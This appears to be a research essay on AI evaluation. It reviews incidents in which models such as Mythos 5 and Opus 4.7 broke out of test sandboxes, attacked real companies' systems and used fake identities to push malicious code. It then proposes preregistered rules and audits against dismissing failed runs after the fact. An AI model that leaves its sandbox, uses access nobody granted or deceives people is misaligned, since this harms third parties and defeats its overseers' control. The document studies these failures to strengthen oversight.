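The case for blaming the set-up is stronger for Opus 4.7. It knew that the company was real but seems to have assumed that the organisers had arranged access. Nobody had told it which systems were off limits, and clear information about permission greatly reduced or stopped its attacks. But this doesn't explain why it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked exactly who had authorised it to attack a real company's production system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

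In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. In replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been lucky. A model that gets several partly independent chances to stop may still stop eventually, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether that was the case here.

The set-up also made this model's task impossible partway through, because its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the researchers added an instruction that let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Having no legitimate way to quit was probably an important cause of this incident.

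Resampling provides only limited evidence for the claim about the model's behaviour. The replays started after the model had already spent many steps on the task, so some of the bad behaviour may have continued what was in the transcript. As Anthropic describes them, the edits added later evidence but left the original false statement in place. A cleaner test would give the model accurate instructions from the beginning, with the machine still online. In July, Anthropic had thought that telling the models they had internet access might have changed their behaviour.

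Asking the model questions is even less reliable. When researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript shortly after the model committed to its plan and asked about real-world effects, it acknowledged them in close to 90% of answers. In the resampling experiment, which started from about the same stage, the figure was 10% with unedited evidence. Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the answers, so neither number is a good measure of what the model believed.

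### What the 82% figure measures

The assessment also includes a separate experiment, in which Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted area and ran it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. This figure is separate from the rate at which harmful behaviour recurred in the replays. Anthropic reports 150 runs, apparently for each model, which would make about 123 harmful runs.

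"Severely harmful" included deceiving a person or faking an identity, as well as breaking into a third party's system. Anthropic also expects the rates to be higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour and could adapt its approach. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack something on a misconfigured machine, let alone in ordinary use.

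In every harmful run, the model treated something about the situation as fake, which supports the July explanation. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it dismissed the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it believed the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Everything was simulated, so this time the model was right about the things it considered fake. Harming systems that a model correctly identifies as fake is much less worrying than harming real ones, but a model that often mistakes real systems for fake ones can't safely act on that distinction.

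### The same fault with a different model

If a fault fully explained an action, other models in the same position should take it about as often. Anthropic cut off its incident transcripts just before the harmful steps, gave them to Claude models, including Mythos 5, and sampled one turn. The false prompt and the open connection were the same for every model. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, it held back about 23% of the time in the new samples, while Mythos 5.1 held back about 85% of the time and Claude Opus 5 held back every time.

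The results from the other transcripts are less clear. At the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company, most models went ahead more often than not, which suggests that the situation itself was misleading. At the key point in the internal research model's run, the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never did. Each model was continuing a transcript that another model had written, so its next step may differ from what it would have done in its own run.

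Even if every model had gone ahead, that wouldn't have excused them, because models from one company share much of their training and may share the same weakness. The proper comparison is with a careful agent, for which other models are only a convenient substitute.

A training experiment avoids part of this problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible and one without. It released the second, partly because employees found it more usable. Researchers later took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. In simulated scenarios, this version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions faced the same scenarios, so the test set-up can't explain the gap.

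In November, Anthropic published an evaluation called Siren that recreates the original accident on purpose. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate misconfiguration or an easily found flaw. The models received routine maintenance tasks, some of which they couldn't finish without leaving the sandbox. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

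In Siren, Clubic reports, the models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when researchers described it and gave them six rules. Mythos 5 still left it in nearly a quarter of scenarios. This comes closer to a clean test than resampling did, because the models had accurate rules from the start. The results suggest that both the set-up and the model contributed to the July incidents.

The good results need checking too. The four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether the newer models were cautious because of their training or because they suspected a test. If suspicion made them cautious, the test partly explains the good results, as Anthropic first said it did for the bad ones.

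Nearly all of this evidence is Anthropic's research on its own models. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, and two separate METR publications are easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August. A METR study from November, which The Indian Express covered in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is about AI research inside Anthropic.

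### The UK institute's permissive settings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they could do if someone misused them. During one such evaluation, between July 25 and 28, agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

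Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The objection to these results is that the test settings didn't match the products people use. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards and that the AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Dunton (2026) also reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that neither model is commercially available in the configuration the institute tested.

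The switched-off safeguards are a good reason not to treat 10 runs in 122 as a forecast of what customers will experience, because safeguards can block an attack that a model attempts. When Anthropic ran its cyber misuse classifiers on the transcripts of its own three main incidents, it found that they would have stopped all three. But these classifiers act on what the model reads and writes. Switching them off removes a barrier, which supports the opportunity claim, but it doesn't explain why the model tried to deceive a stranger.

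The permissive settings also can't explain why five of the seven models took no such action under them. This comparison is tentative, because the 17 actions can't be counted as independent events and the totals don't show how many runs each model had. A model with more runs would have had more opportunities to act.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The same uncertainty arises in Siren, and it concerns the newer models' good behaviour rather than what Mythos 5 did.

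### What a rule written beforehand would have decided

A dismissal rule for these exercises would have needed separate criteria for skill and conduct. Reviewers could void any run that used the accidental connection as a measure of skill, whether or not the model found the flag, because outside systems weren't part of the task. They could still keep every attack on an outside system as a safety finding about conduct, unless they showed that false or missing information from the test was enough to explain it. They would show this by replaying the run from the last step before the model left the test and giving the model better information.

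The outcome would depend on how much the model is told in the replay. Mythos 5 gave up its original route when a message stated that the host was real, and Opus 4.7 left the company alone when the operator prohibited access. If the rule allowed such explicit corrections, reviewers could blame the test for both incidents. Mythos 5's attack would remain a finding about the model if reviewers instead had to judge what a model does once it has good reason to doubt what it was told.

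The stricter version is better for a safety test because an agent at work will often have incomplete or mistaken instructions, and nobody will tell it when it matters that a system is real. Evaluators would still have to choose the version before seeing any replays.

Under the stricter rule, Opus 4.7's attack would also stay on record as a failure to check for permission, with a note that the prompt had set no limits. The internal research model's attack would stay on record too, with a note that the model had no legitimate way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 has the strongest excuse, because it repeatedly tried to stop and a broken command in the harness prevented it. But Anthropic hasn't published replays of that run, and the broken command doesn't explain why the model broke into someone else's machine. Its conduct would remain a finding, marked as only partly explained.

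The UK institute's results would also stay, since its settings were intentional. They would count as findings about models without safeguards, not about the commercial products.

Clearer prompts would make future cases easier to classify. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A configuration error can make the claim false, and we can fairly say that a model acting on it was misled. The instruction still applies even if somebody leaves the connection open, so a model that understands it and goes online anyway has disobeyed.

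## Writing the dismissal rule before the test

A rule for Anthropic's exercises would have had to settle how much a replay may tell the model. Every evaluation involves choices of this kind, and evaluators who leave them open will make them once they know the score. A usable dismissal rule fixes seven things:

- The faults it covers. "Infrastructure problems" is too vague, because most long runs have one. Reviewers can check "the system killed the container below its memory limit".
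- The evidence each fault requires, such as a line in the system log. This does the same job as FDA's "assignable cause".
- Who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and what they may see.
- What happens to the run.
- How many times the evaluators may rerun it.
- How many faults stop the whole test.
- What the evaluators do about a fault nobody foresaw.

The stopping number protects against a harness that breaks more runs than the evaluators expected. If a harness normally breaks 1% of runs, the chance of six or more broken runs in 100 is roughly one in 2,000. Evaluators who see a sixth broken run should suspect that something has changed and stop replacing runs one at a time.

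No list of faults is complete, so it matters how evaluators treat faults they didn't foresee. If they may dismiss a run for any unlisted fault they find convincing, the list doesn't constrain them, but if they may never do so, they will sometimes have to publish a number they believe is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to keep the run in the main result and publish a second figure without it, noting that the exclusion was decided after the test.

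### A strict clause from a study of languages

Zhu and Wang's study plan from October 2026, *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, contains a detailed example. They plan to give three open models the same problems in English and seven other languages, and to vary the language in which each model writes out its reasoning. They will record correct answers, tokens, time and energy. The initial plan has 47,520 main runs, and they have not reported any results from them.

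Section 6.8 of the plan covers exclusions and retries. Its rules depend on admission, which is when the software that runs the model starts handling the content of a request.

| Event | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| The machine or connection fails before admission, for a reason shown to be unrelated to the language condition | The evaluators may replace it once |
| The same run appears twice in the records | They exclude the duplicate |
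| The request is too long, or a content policy rejects it | It counts as a failure |
| The run times out, crashes, runs out of memory or gives a malformed answer | It counts as a failure |
| The operator cancels the run after admission | It counts as a failure |
| A time or energy reading is corrupted | Only that reading is missing, and the answer still counts |
| A record fails an integrity check | The conclusions that depend on it go on hold |

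The dividing line is at admission because the language of a request can affect almost everything that happens later. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so it may need more time and memory. In a hypothetical case, a model attempts 100 problems in Thai, times out on 20 and solves 60 of the rest. In English it times out on 5 and solves 70 of the rest. If the evaluators exclude the timeouts, which are part of what the study set out to measure, Thai comes out slightly ahead, at 75% to 74%. If they count timeouts as failures, English leads by 70% to 60%.

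The word "demonstrably" in the clause puts the burden of proof on the evaluators. If they can't show that an early failure had nothing to do with the language condition, the run stays. When they replace a run, both attempts remain in the record under separate identities. They may never rerun a valid result to improve it. Counting cancelled runs as failures stops an operator from excluding a run by cancelling it when it is going badly.

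Zhu and Wang have separate rules for faults in their measuring equipment. They use fixed prompts, called anchors, to check that time and energy readings are stable. If a check fails, they treat the affected readings as missing but keep the models' answers. They may make one recovery run to see whether the equipment works again, but they exclude that run from the results. A second failure stops data collection. They assume a missing energy reading could be anything from zero to a maximum fixed beforehand, and a claim that one condition saves energy must hold at both extremes.

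If a server bug crashes a run just after admission, the run counts as a failure under this clause, even though the model didn't cause the crash. Counting random crashes this way does little harm to a comparison between languages, but it would understate what a model can do at its best. The clause also doesn't cover wrong answer keys, which evaluators of less tightly controlled tasks would need to add as a reason for dismissal.

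Evaluators shouldn't copy the clause into a dangerous-capability test without changing the default, which counts crashes as failures. That default is strict in the language study, but in a test of whether a model can break into a network, it would make the model look safer. An operator could also make the model look safer by cancelling a promising break-in.

### What current guidance asks for

Vaccaro's registration template is the closest proposal to a dismissal rule. It requires researchers to decide beforehand how they will exclude malformed, refused or filtered responses and what timeouts and retry limits they will use. It also allows planned changes if researchers write down the conditions for them. In her example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and use harder items if it is above 90%. A dismissal rule can take the same form by requiring a replacement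 run if a particular entry appears in the log.

The template is for behavioural experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants, so its exclusion criteria concern responses more than infrastructure. An evaluator adapting it for long agent runs would need to add criteria for container failures, provider outages and broken scorers.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a more general procedure for planning and reporting AI evaluations. At step 3.2, evaluators submit their goals, design and plan to a time-stamped repository. At step 6.4, they file a final report that explains any deviation. The plan also lists risks and a contingency for each, and a dismissal rule would fit naturally there.

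However, inclusion and exclusion criteria first appear in the task list for step 5.1, after the evaluators have collected the data and looked for anomalies. Evaluators must document the criteria, but they can choose them after seeing the results. The earlier data preparation step also calls for removing incomplete or corrupted records, which could easily include a crashed run. Anyone using the procedure to limit post-hoc dismissal should put both the criteria and the rules for removing records in the plan they register at step 3.2.

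The July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Its definition of preregistration includes approving the experiments and draft reports before evaluators start setting up the model for testing. The document builds on AI evaluation guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and takes from it three principles for test design: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use) and cost control.

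The network's section on debugging is much looser than its definition of preregistration. It says evaluators who find a problem should document it, assess whether it justifies rerunning part of the evaluation, and record what they did, but the document gives no criteria for that assessment. It also advises them to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs or anomalous outputs. This is sensible advice for finding bugs, but on a capability benchmark it means failures get more scrutiny than successes unless the evaluators also read a comparable sample of successes.

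The same document offers a partial solution in its advice on tuning prompts and settings. It recommends splitting the test items into separate sets and using only one for the final result, with 20% to 30% of the items in that set as a starting point. If evaluators look for harness bugs on the other items, they can fix most of the bugs before any result counts.

OpenAI lists faults more fully than most. Its May 2026 playbook names missing files, unreliable services, incorrect answer keys, ambiguous prompts and unfair scoring, and says reports should explain how confirmed cases affected the score. It doesn't tell evaluators to decide beforehand which faults justify exclusion, so they could follow it fully and still choose exclusions after seeing the score.

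*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, reports should explain how evaluators handled ambiguous questions and state whether they chose the score thresholds before or after the test. One sample passage describes graders who discussed their disagreements and excluded the 7% of responses on which they couldn't agree. A reader couldn't tell from this whether the evaluators had planned the exclusion. The standard is meant to cover the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests themselves.

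| Guidance | What evaluators fix beforehand | What they disclose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro | Grounds for excluding responses, retry limits and timeouts | Deviations from the plan |
| Carro and colleagues | Goals, methods, analysis and contingency plans | Exclusion criteria and deviations |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Experiments and draft reports, if they preregister | Problems found and how they dealt with them |
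| OpenAI | For comparisons between models, the harness or set of harnesses | Checks for faults and their effect on the score |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Score thresholds | Treatment of ambiguous questions, and when they set the thresholds |

Only Vaccaro's template requires evaluators to state grounds for exclusion before the test, and those grounds cover just part of what can go wrong. The other four documents would make dismissals easier to see, but evaluators could follow them and still choose the grounds after the test.

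### Checks before the first scored run

Evaluators can avoid many disputes by finding faults before anyone has a result to defend. A readiness check does this by testing the evaluation itself against a required outcome. On a capability benchmark, evaluators can run the calibration cases described earlier (the task author's solution and an empty one) on the same machines and with the same settings as the real runs. If either case gets the wrong verdict, they repair the test before starting the real runs.

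Safety tests need different checks. Evaluators can run a fixed script of commands that commits the prohibited act, to confirm that the scorer detects it, and a second script that completes the task properly and should pass. They should also try to reach an outside address from the sandbox, which would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises. Finally, they should test the command for giving up, which was broken when the early Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use it.

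At least one check should last as long as a real run. The target in one of Anthropic's exercises shut down after 24 hours, which a ten-minute check wouldn't have revealed.

Zhu and Wang have already made 40 trial runs of their software. Of these, 33 finished, seven reached their length limit, and none ended in an infrastructure error. Their plan permanently excludes these runs from the results, so nobody can later decide to count the good ones.

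Forty clean runs are limited evidence that a harness has no intermittent faults. A fault that affects 3% of runs at random has a 30% chance of not appearing in any of the 40, and evaluators need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With no errors in 40 runs, the true error rate could still be about 7%. Scripted agents don't call a model, so a hundred runs with them may cost very little. They can't test the connection to the model's provider, so evaluators also need some practice runs with a real model.

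Carro and colleagues place pilot tests after registration and let evaluators adjust the protocol afterwards, provided they document the changes. For a dismissal rule, it's better to run the pilots first, on tasks that won't count, and then register a rule that reflects what the evaluators learned. Otherwise the registered version will be out of date when the scored runs begin. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried. This lets readers judge whether researchers used the pilots only to fix the test or also to steer it towards a result.

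Evaluators can also repeat a short readiness check about every 20 runs, much as chemists periodically remeasure a reference solution. If a check fails, they have reason to examine every run since the last check that passed.

### Who decides

Software can apply much of a dismissal rule. If the rule allows a new run when the host fails before the task arrives, the harness can check the log and start one without anyone seeing a score. People must still judge cases where the evidence is ambiguous, and they may want a particular answer.

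The US Army has long faced this problem when it tests equipment for reliability. Before a test, it agrees on a failure definition and scoring criteria. The failure definition lists the functions a system must perform and specifies how large a drop in performance counts as a failure. The scoring criteria explain how to classify each incident the testers report.

A scoring conference then reviews the incidents. It normally includes the office developing the system, representatives of the soldiers who will use it, and independent evaluators. They can rule an incident "no test" if, for example, the measuring equipment caused it or the testers used the system outside its intended conditions. Otherwise, they classify its severity and cause, such as the hardware, the software, the crew or the manual. A crew member's mistake isn't automatically "no test", because crews in real use make mistakes too.

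The conference isn't outcome-blind, since its members read reports of what failed. Its main protections are the criteria agreed beforehand and the members' different interests. The development office would like the system to pass, while the users will have to rely on it. A comparable panel for AI evaluations could include the developer, an outside evaluator and a representative of the people at risk if the model misbehaves. It would also help to record the cause of an incident separately from the decision whether to count it, as the Army does, so that a later reader can accept the account of what broke and still disagree about whether the run should count.

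AI evaluators control what reviewers see, so they can partly blind them by cutting the transcript just after the suspected fault. Hiding only the final score isn't enough if the transcript still shows an agent deleting a protected file. The reviewers state what the fault changed, such as which information the model lost, and which later actions this could explain. Someone compares their answer with the rest of the run only after they have given it. In the earlier example of a network timeout at step 12, reviewers who saw that the retry had restored everything would have to say, before they knew about the deletion at step 60, that the timeout explained nothing.

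### Proving when the rule was written

A rule only limits post-hoc dismissal if outsiders can tell that it was written before the test. The simplest way to show this is to file the rule in a public registry. The Open Science Framework and AsPredicted both accept research plans, and the Open Science Framework records the date and can keep a plan hidden until the researchers release it.

Some plans are too sensitive to publish, for example if they describe a test of biological knowledge. The evaluator can instead deposit the plan with an outside body that records the date and later confirms the contents. McCaslin and colleagues include sample wording for a report in which the developer registered a 60% threshold with another organisation. Carro and colleagues also allow private registration with trusted third parties or review boards, but do not settle who would receive and manage these plans.

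An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash to prove that a plan existed before the test without revealing it in advance. A program converts the plan's file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. The evaluator publishes the string before the test and the file afterwards, and anyone can run the program to check that they match. Evaluators can do the same for the harness code, the prompts and the scorer, so that others can detect later edits.

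A hash has several weaknesses:

- The date comes from the place where the evaluator published the string. Dates inside a private code repository prove little, because its owner can set them.
- If a plan has only a few likely versions, an outsider can hash each one and find the match. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.
- An evaluator could publish hashes of ten different rules and later reveal the most convenient one. Each hash therefore has to name the test it belongs to, and the evaluator has to reveal all of them.

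None of these methods shows that the evaluator hadn't already run the test. Vaccaro asks researchers to attest that data collection hasn't begun, which relies on their honesty. An outside evaluator can offer stronger proof by registering the rule before it gets access to the model. This fits the international network's definition of preregistration, in which approval comes before the model is set up. A developer can't offer the same proof for its own model, because it has access throughout training. Outsiders would have to rely on the developer's run logs, or on a third party that had watched the test.

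Evaluators can also lock the results until someone has checked the records. Zhu and Wang's plan includes empty results tables, which evaluators can fill in only after an independent checker has accounted for every scheduled run, attempt and final state. This prevents the evaluators from seeing a disappointing table and then looking for broken runs.

### A model rule for the 100-run test

A complete rule for the 100-run safety test, which repeats one scenario and requires a failure rate below 10%, could read as follows.

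1. Before the first run, scripted agents go through the scenario 100 times and commit the act in half of them. The scorer must judge all 100 correctly, with no more than one crash. The evaluators also confirm that the sandbox can't reach the internet and that the command for giving up works. They then make ten practice runs with an older model.

2. Only the following events count as faults.

| Fault | Evidence | Action |
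|---|---|---|
| The machine or connection fails before the model receives the task | A harness log with no output from the model | Replace the run |
| The provider or host machine fails partway through, before any prohibited act | An error code or system log showing that the model was within its limits | Replace the run |
| The model receives instructions that differ from the registered text | An automatic comparison of the two texts | Replace the run, whatever its verdict |
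| The scorer departs from the registered definition of the act | Two reviewers who judge the action without seeing the scorer's verdict | Correct the scorer and rescore every run |

3. All other runs keep their verdicts, including those with refusals, malformed replies, timeouts that a retry resolved, or a model that used up its time or memory. Unless the model received the wrong instructions, a prohibited act stands even if the machine crashes afterwards. A run that an operator cancels counts as a prohibited act.

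4. The harness checks all 100 runs for the faults it can detect. Unclear cases go to three reviewers, only one of whom works for the developer. They see the transcript up to the suspected fault and decide by majority.

5. Each run may have one replacement, and both records are kept. If the replacement also has a fault that calls for replacement, the run counts as a prohibited act.

6. The test stops when a sixth run needs replacing. If the model has already committed the act in ten runs without a listed fault, it has missed the limit. Otherwise, the evaluators repair the harness, repeat the readiness checks and start again with 100 new runs. They may restart once, and they publish the results of the stopped test. If the second test also stops, it can't support a release.

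7. If the evaluators find a fault that isn't on the list, the affected runs keep their verdicts. The evaluators describe the fault and may publish a second figure without those runs, but the release decision uses the main figure.

8. The evaluators deposit this rule, the prompts, the harness code and the scorer with an outside body before the first run. The final report lists every fault, replacement and departure from the rule.

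The numbers are judgement calls, and another evaluator could justify a limit of three or eight replacements. With a limit of five, replaced runs can change the reported rate by at most five percentage points. The restart in clause 6 depends on the number of faults, not the score, so a developer can't use it to escape a bad result the way it could by repeating a failed test.

In the original example, voiding 12 failing runs and 4 passing ones cut the failure rate from 20% to 9.5%. Suppose ten of those failing runs had a brief timeout that a retry resolved, and in the other two the container crashed after the act. Under the rule, all 12 keep their verdicts. Suppose also that one of the four passing runs had a similar timeout and the host machine failed during the other three. The evaluators would replace those three, and the final failure rate would be between 20% and 23%, which is above the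 limit.

The developer would have a much better case if all 16 runs had received a corrupted prompt that permitted the act. The automatic comparison would have caught this, and the test would have stopped at the sixth affected run. At most eight prohibited acts would have come from runs with the correct prompt, so the model wouldn't yet have missed the limit. The developer would be entitled to a new test with the right instructions, but it couldn't report the 9.5%.

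## Detecting dismissals made after the result

A developer could register all eight clauses and then quietly ignore them. Whether anyone notices depends on the records it shares. Outsiders can tell from a published report that runs are missing, and from a registered plan that the evaluators changed a rule. They usually need the logs to tell whether the evaluators dismissed unwelcome results more readily than welcome ones.

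### Counting the runs in the report

Every run the evaluators started should appear either in the reported total or on a list of voided, replaced or unscored runs. In the 100-run safety test, 16 runs were voided, none were repeated and 84 were scored. If the developer had repeated the 16 voided runs, the record would show 116 runs started and 100 scored.

A single percentage can sometimes show that runs were left out. For example, 100 runs can't produce a failure rate of 9.5%, because the number of failures must be whole. Among totals up to 100, only 21, 42, 63, 74, 84 and 95 runs can produce a rate that rounds to 9.5%, so at least five runs are missing. This check works only for small tests, because almost any percentage is possible with several thousand runs.

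A fuller count can also show where the scores came from. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studied whether six models withhold medical advice that a patient needs. Gringras put 60 scenarios to each model ten times, for a total of 3,600 responses, but the main results use 785 scores from a more detailed grading procedure. Of these, 540 cover five attempts by each model at 18 scenarios. The other 245 cover one attempt by each model at the remaining 42 scenarios, except for seven that are missing because GPT-5.2 had returned no response by the time of grading. The 540 came from an earlier pilot, so 69% of the scores behind the main results are not from the 3,600 responses. Gringras discloses this as a departure from the registered plan.

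Counting runs shows whether any are missing or came from somewhere else, but not why. It also can't reveal an entire test that a developer ran and never mentioned after disliking the result.

### Comparing the report with the registered plan

If the evaluators registered a dismissal rule, a reader can check whether they followed each clause, changed it openly, changed it without saying so, or did not address it in the report.

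Medical researchers have done this on a large scale. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. For each trial, they listed the outcomes specified in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial, then looked for each one in the published article. They did not criticise changes to the outcomes if the trial's researchers declared them in the article.

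Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its main outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

These percentages on outcome switching show that registration alone doesn't keep researchers to their plans, even in journals with strict reporting standards. They aren't an estimate of how often AI evaluators dismiss results, because voiding changes which runs a study counts rather than which outcomes. An undeclared change isn't proof of bad faith, since a researcher may have had a good reason and forgotten to mention it.

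IatroBench is a smaller case that readers can check in detail. It scores omission harm from 0, when nothing important is missing, to 4, when the model gives no help. One of its two main hypotheses was that each model's typical score would be above 0.5. The registered test used an average score for each scenario and excluded empty outputs, but the analysis used individual responses and scored empty outputs as 4.

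All six models pass the test under the rule Gringras used, each with a p-value below 0.0001. Five pass under the registered rule, and GPT-5.2 fails with p = 0.08. The latest version of the paper gives both results. A table in an earlier version compared the registered tests with the ones Gringras ran and listed no deviation for this test.

The same table omitted a second discrepancy. The registered criterion for harmful statements required the top of a model's 95% confidence interval to be no higher than 0.5. The earlier version listed four models as passing, including DeepSeek V3.2, which averaged 0.48 but had an interval reaching 0.58. The latest version lists three. A reader with the registration and the earlier paper could have found this discrepancy without any logs, which is a good reason to have an outsider make the comparison.

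Gringras changed two things at once in the omission test, so the two results don't show which change mattered. The scenario averages in the paper can separate the two effects. If the test uses those averages, as registered, but still scores the empty outputs as 4, the p-value for GPT-5.2 is about 0.0006. Scoring the empty outputs is therefore enough to turn a miss into a clear pass.

There is a reasonable case for the changed rule, since a patient who receives a blank reply has received no help. But the change also favours the hypothesis, and a reader who saw only the six passes couldn't tell that one of them depended on it. Readers who see both results can tell that the general finding still holds and that the GPT-5.2 result is weaker.

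### Audit trails

A report and a plan contain only what the evaluators decided to write down. Drug laboratories also keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who created, changed or deleted each piece of data, and when. If an analyst repeats a failed test and files only the second result, the first is still in the trail.

In 2005, FDA inspectors examined the electronic records of Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey. They reported that analysts and supervisors had replaced failing results with passing ones, using methods that included swapping sample vials and changing recorded sample weights. The evidence was in the company's own computers, but someone had to compare it with the official results to find the substitutions, and the company's quality unit had not been reviewing the audit trails. Able recalled its products and stopped manufacturing.

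IatroBench had a replacement in its records too, though Gringras found and disclosed it. In the released score file, five empty GPT-5.2 outputs from the pilot had the scores of non-pilot responses to the same scenarios. Those responses had been graded outside the normal procedure, with a shortened rubric and, in three cases, edited text. Gringras still had the five original records, without which nobody could have undone the replacement, and used them for the published analysis.

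AI evaluation software can leave traces of interrupted and repeated runs. In Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, an evaluation that an operator interrupts from the keyboard still produces a log. Retrying the failed part creates a new log with the same task identifier and leaves the old one in place. An auditor can therefore search for logs that share an identifier and ask what happened in each. A log whose status is still "started" may belong to an evaluation that stopped before finishing.

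These features exist to help engineers recover from crashes, so they are weak protection against an evaluator who wants to hide something. Anyone with access to the folder can delete a log. After a sudden crash, some finished runs may exist only in a temporary database, which Inspect keeps for three days. An engineer who recovers a crashed log can overwrite the original. Inspect can also mark an evaluation as a success when some of its runs ended in errors, so an auditor should count the runs rather than rely on the final status. Evaluators who expect an audit should copy each log to storage that they can't alter.

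### Comparing void rates

With complete logs, an auditor can test whether the evaluators voided failing runs more often than passing ones. In the 100-run example, they voided 12 of 20 failing runs and 4 of 80 passing ones. If they had chosen the 16 runs without regard to the outcome, about three would have been failures, since a fifth of all runs failed.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one. The number of ways to pick 12 of the 20 failing runs and 4 of the 80 passing ones, divided by the number of ways to pick any 16 runs from 100, is

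C(20,12) × C(80,4) / C(100,16)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This comes to about 1.5 in ten million. Adding the even more extreme splits, with 13 to 16 failures among the voided runs, barely changes it. Chance is not a believable explanation for the 12.

The test is much less useful when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails 3 runs in 100, and the evaluators void one of the three along with 2 of the 97 passing runs. If they had picked three runs at random, the probability of including at least one failure would be about 0.09, which most researchers would not treat as evidence of bias. Yet voiding these runs lowers the failure rate from 3% to 2.1%. Dangerous behaviour is often rare, so a safety evaluation may have too few failures for the test to detect even a large distortion.

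An auditor can partly solve this by combining tests. If the same thing happened in ten such tests, the evaluators would have voided 30 runs, ten of them failures. If voiding were unrelated to failure, the expected number of failures among those runs would be less than one, and chance would almost never produce ten. The auditor should calculate the expected number for each test separately and then add them up. Otherwise, one hard test with an unreliable harness could make failures and faults appear connected when they aren't.

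Some faults cause failures, so a low probability does not prove bias. In the earlier coding example, a memory fault hit 20 runs at random and caused 15 of them to fail, and voiding all 20 gave the correct score.

| Test | Failing runs voided | Passing runs voided | Probability if voiding ignored the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.00000015 |
| Safety test with few failures | 1 of 3 | 2 of 97 | 0.09 |
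| Coding test with a memory fault | 15 of 31 | 5 of 69 | 0.000007 |

The evaluators in the coding test did nothing wrong, but their probability is still about 7 in a million. The evaluators in the second test would pass even though they may have voided an inconvenient failure for no good reason.

A better comparison includes only the runs that had the fault. In the coding test, 20 runs had it, according to the system log, and the evaluators voided all of them, whether they passed or failed. If they had voided the 15 failures and kept the five passes, the probability of that split arising by chance would have been about 6 in 100,000, and the memory fault couldn't explain it because all 20 runs had it. Faults may occur at different rates in passing and failing runs, but evaluators who follow a fixed rule should treat a given fault the same way in both.

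To detect dismissals made after the result, an auditor needs a log that identifies any fault in each run and a pass-or-fail verdict for every voided run. The evaluation framework Inspect normally leaves runs with errors unscored, so the auditor can't sort them into passes and failures. With its optional setting for scoring unfinished runs, the log keeps both the error and the score.

### Judging the voided runs again

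For faults that software can't detect, an auditor can ask new reviewers to judge the voided runs without knowing how they ended. The reviewers might receive the 16 voided runs mixed with 16 that the developer counted. Each transcript stops just after any suspected fault and before the outcome becomes clear, and nothing shows which runs the developer voided. The reviewers then apply the registered rule. If the developer had no rule, the auditor has to write one before looking at the runs.

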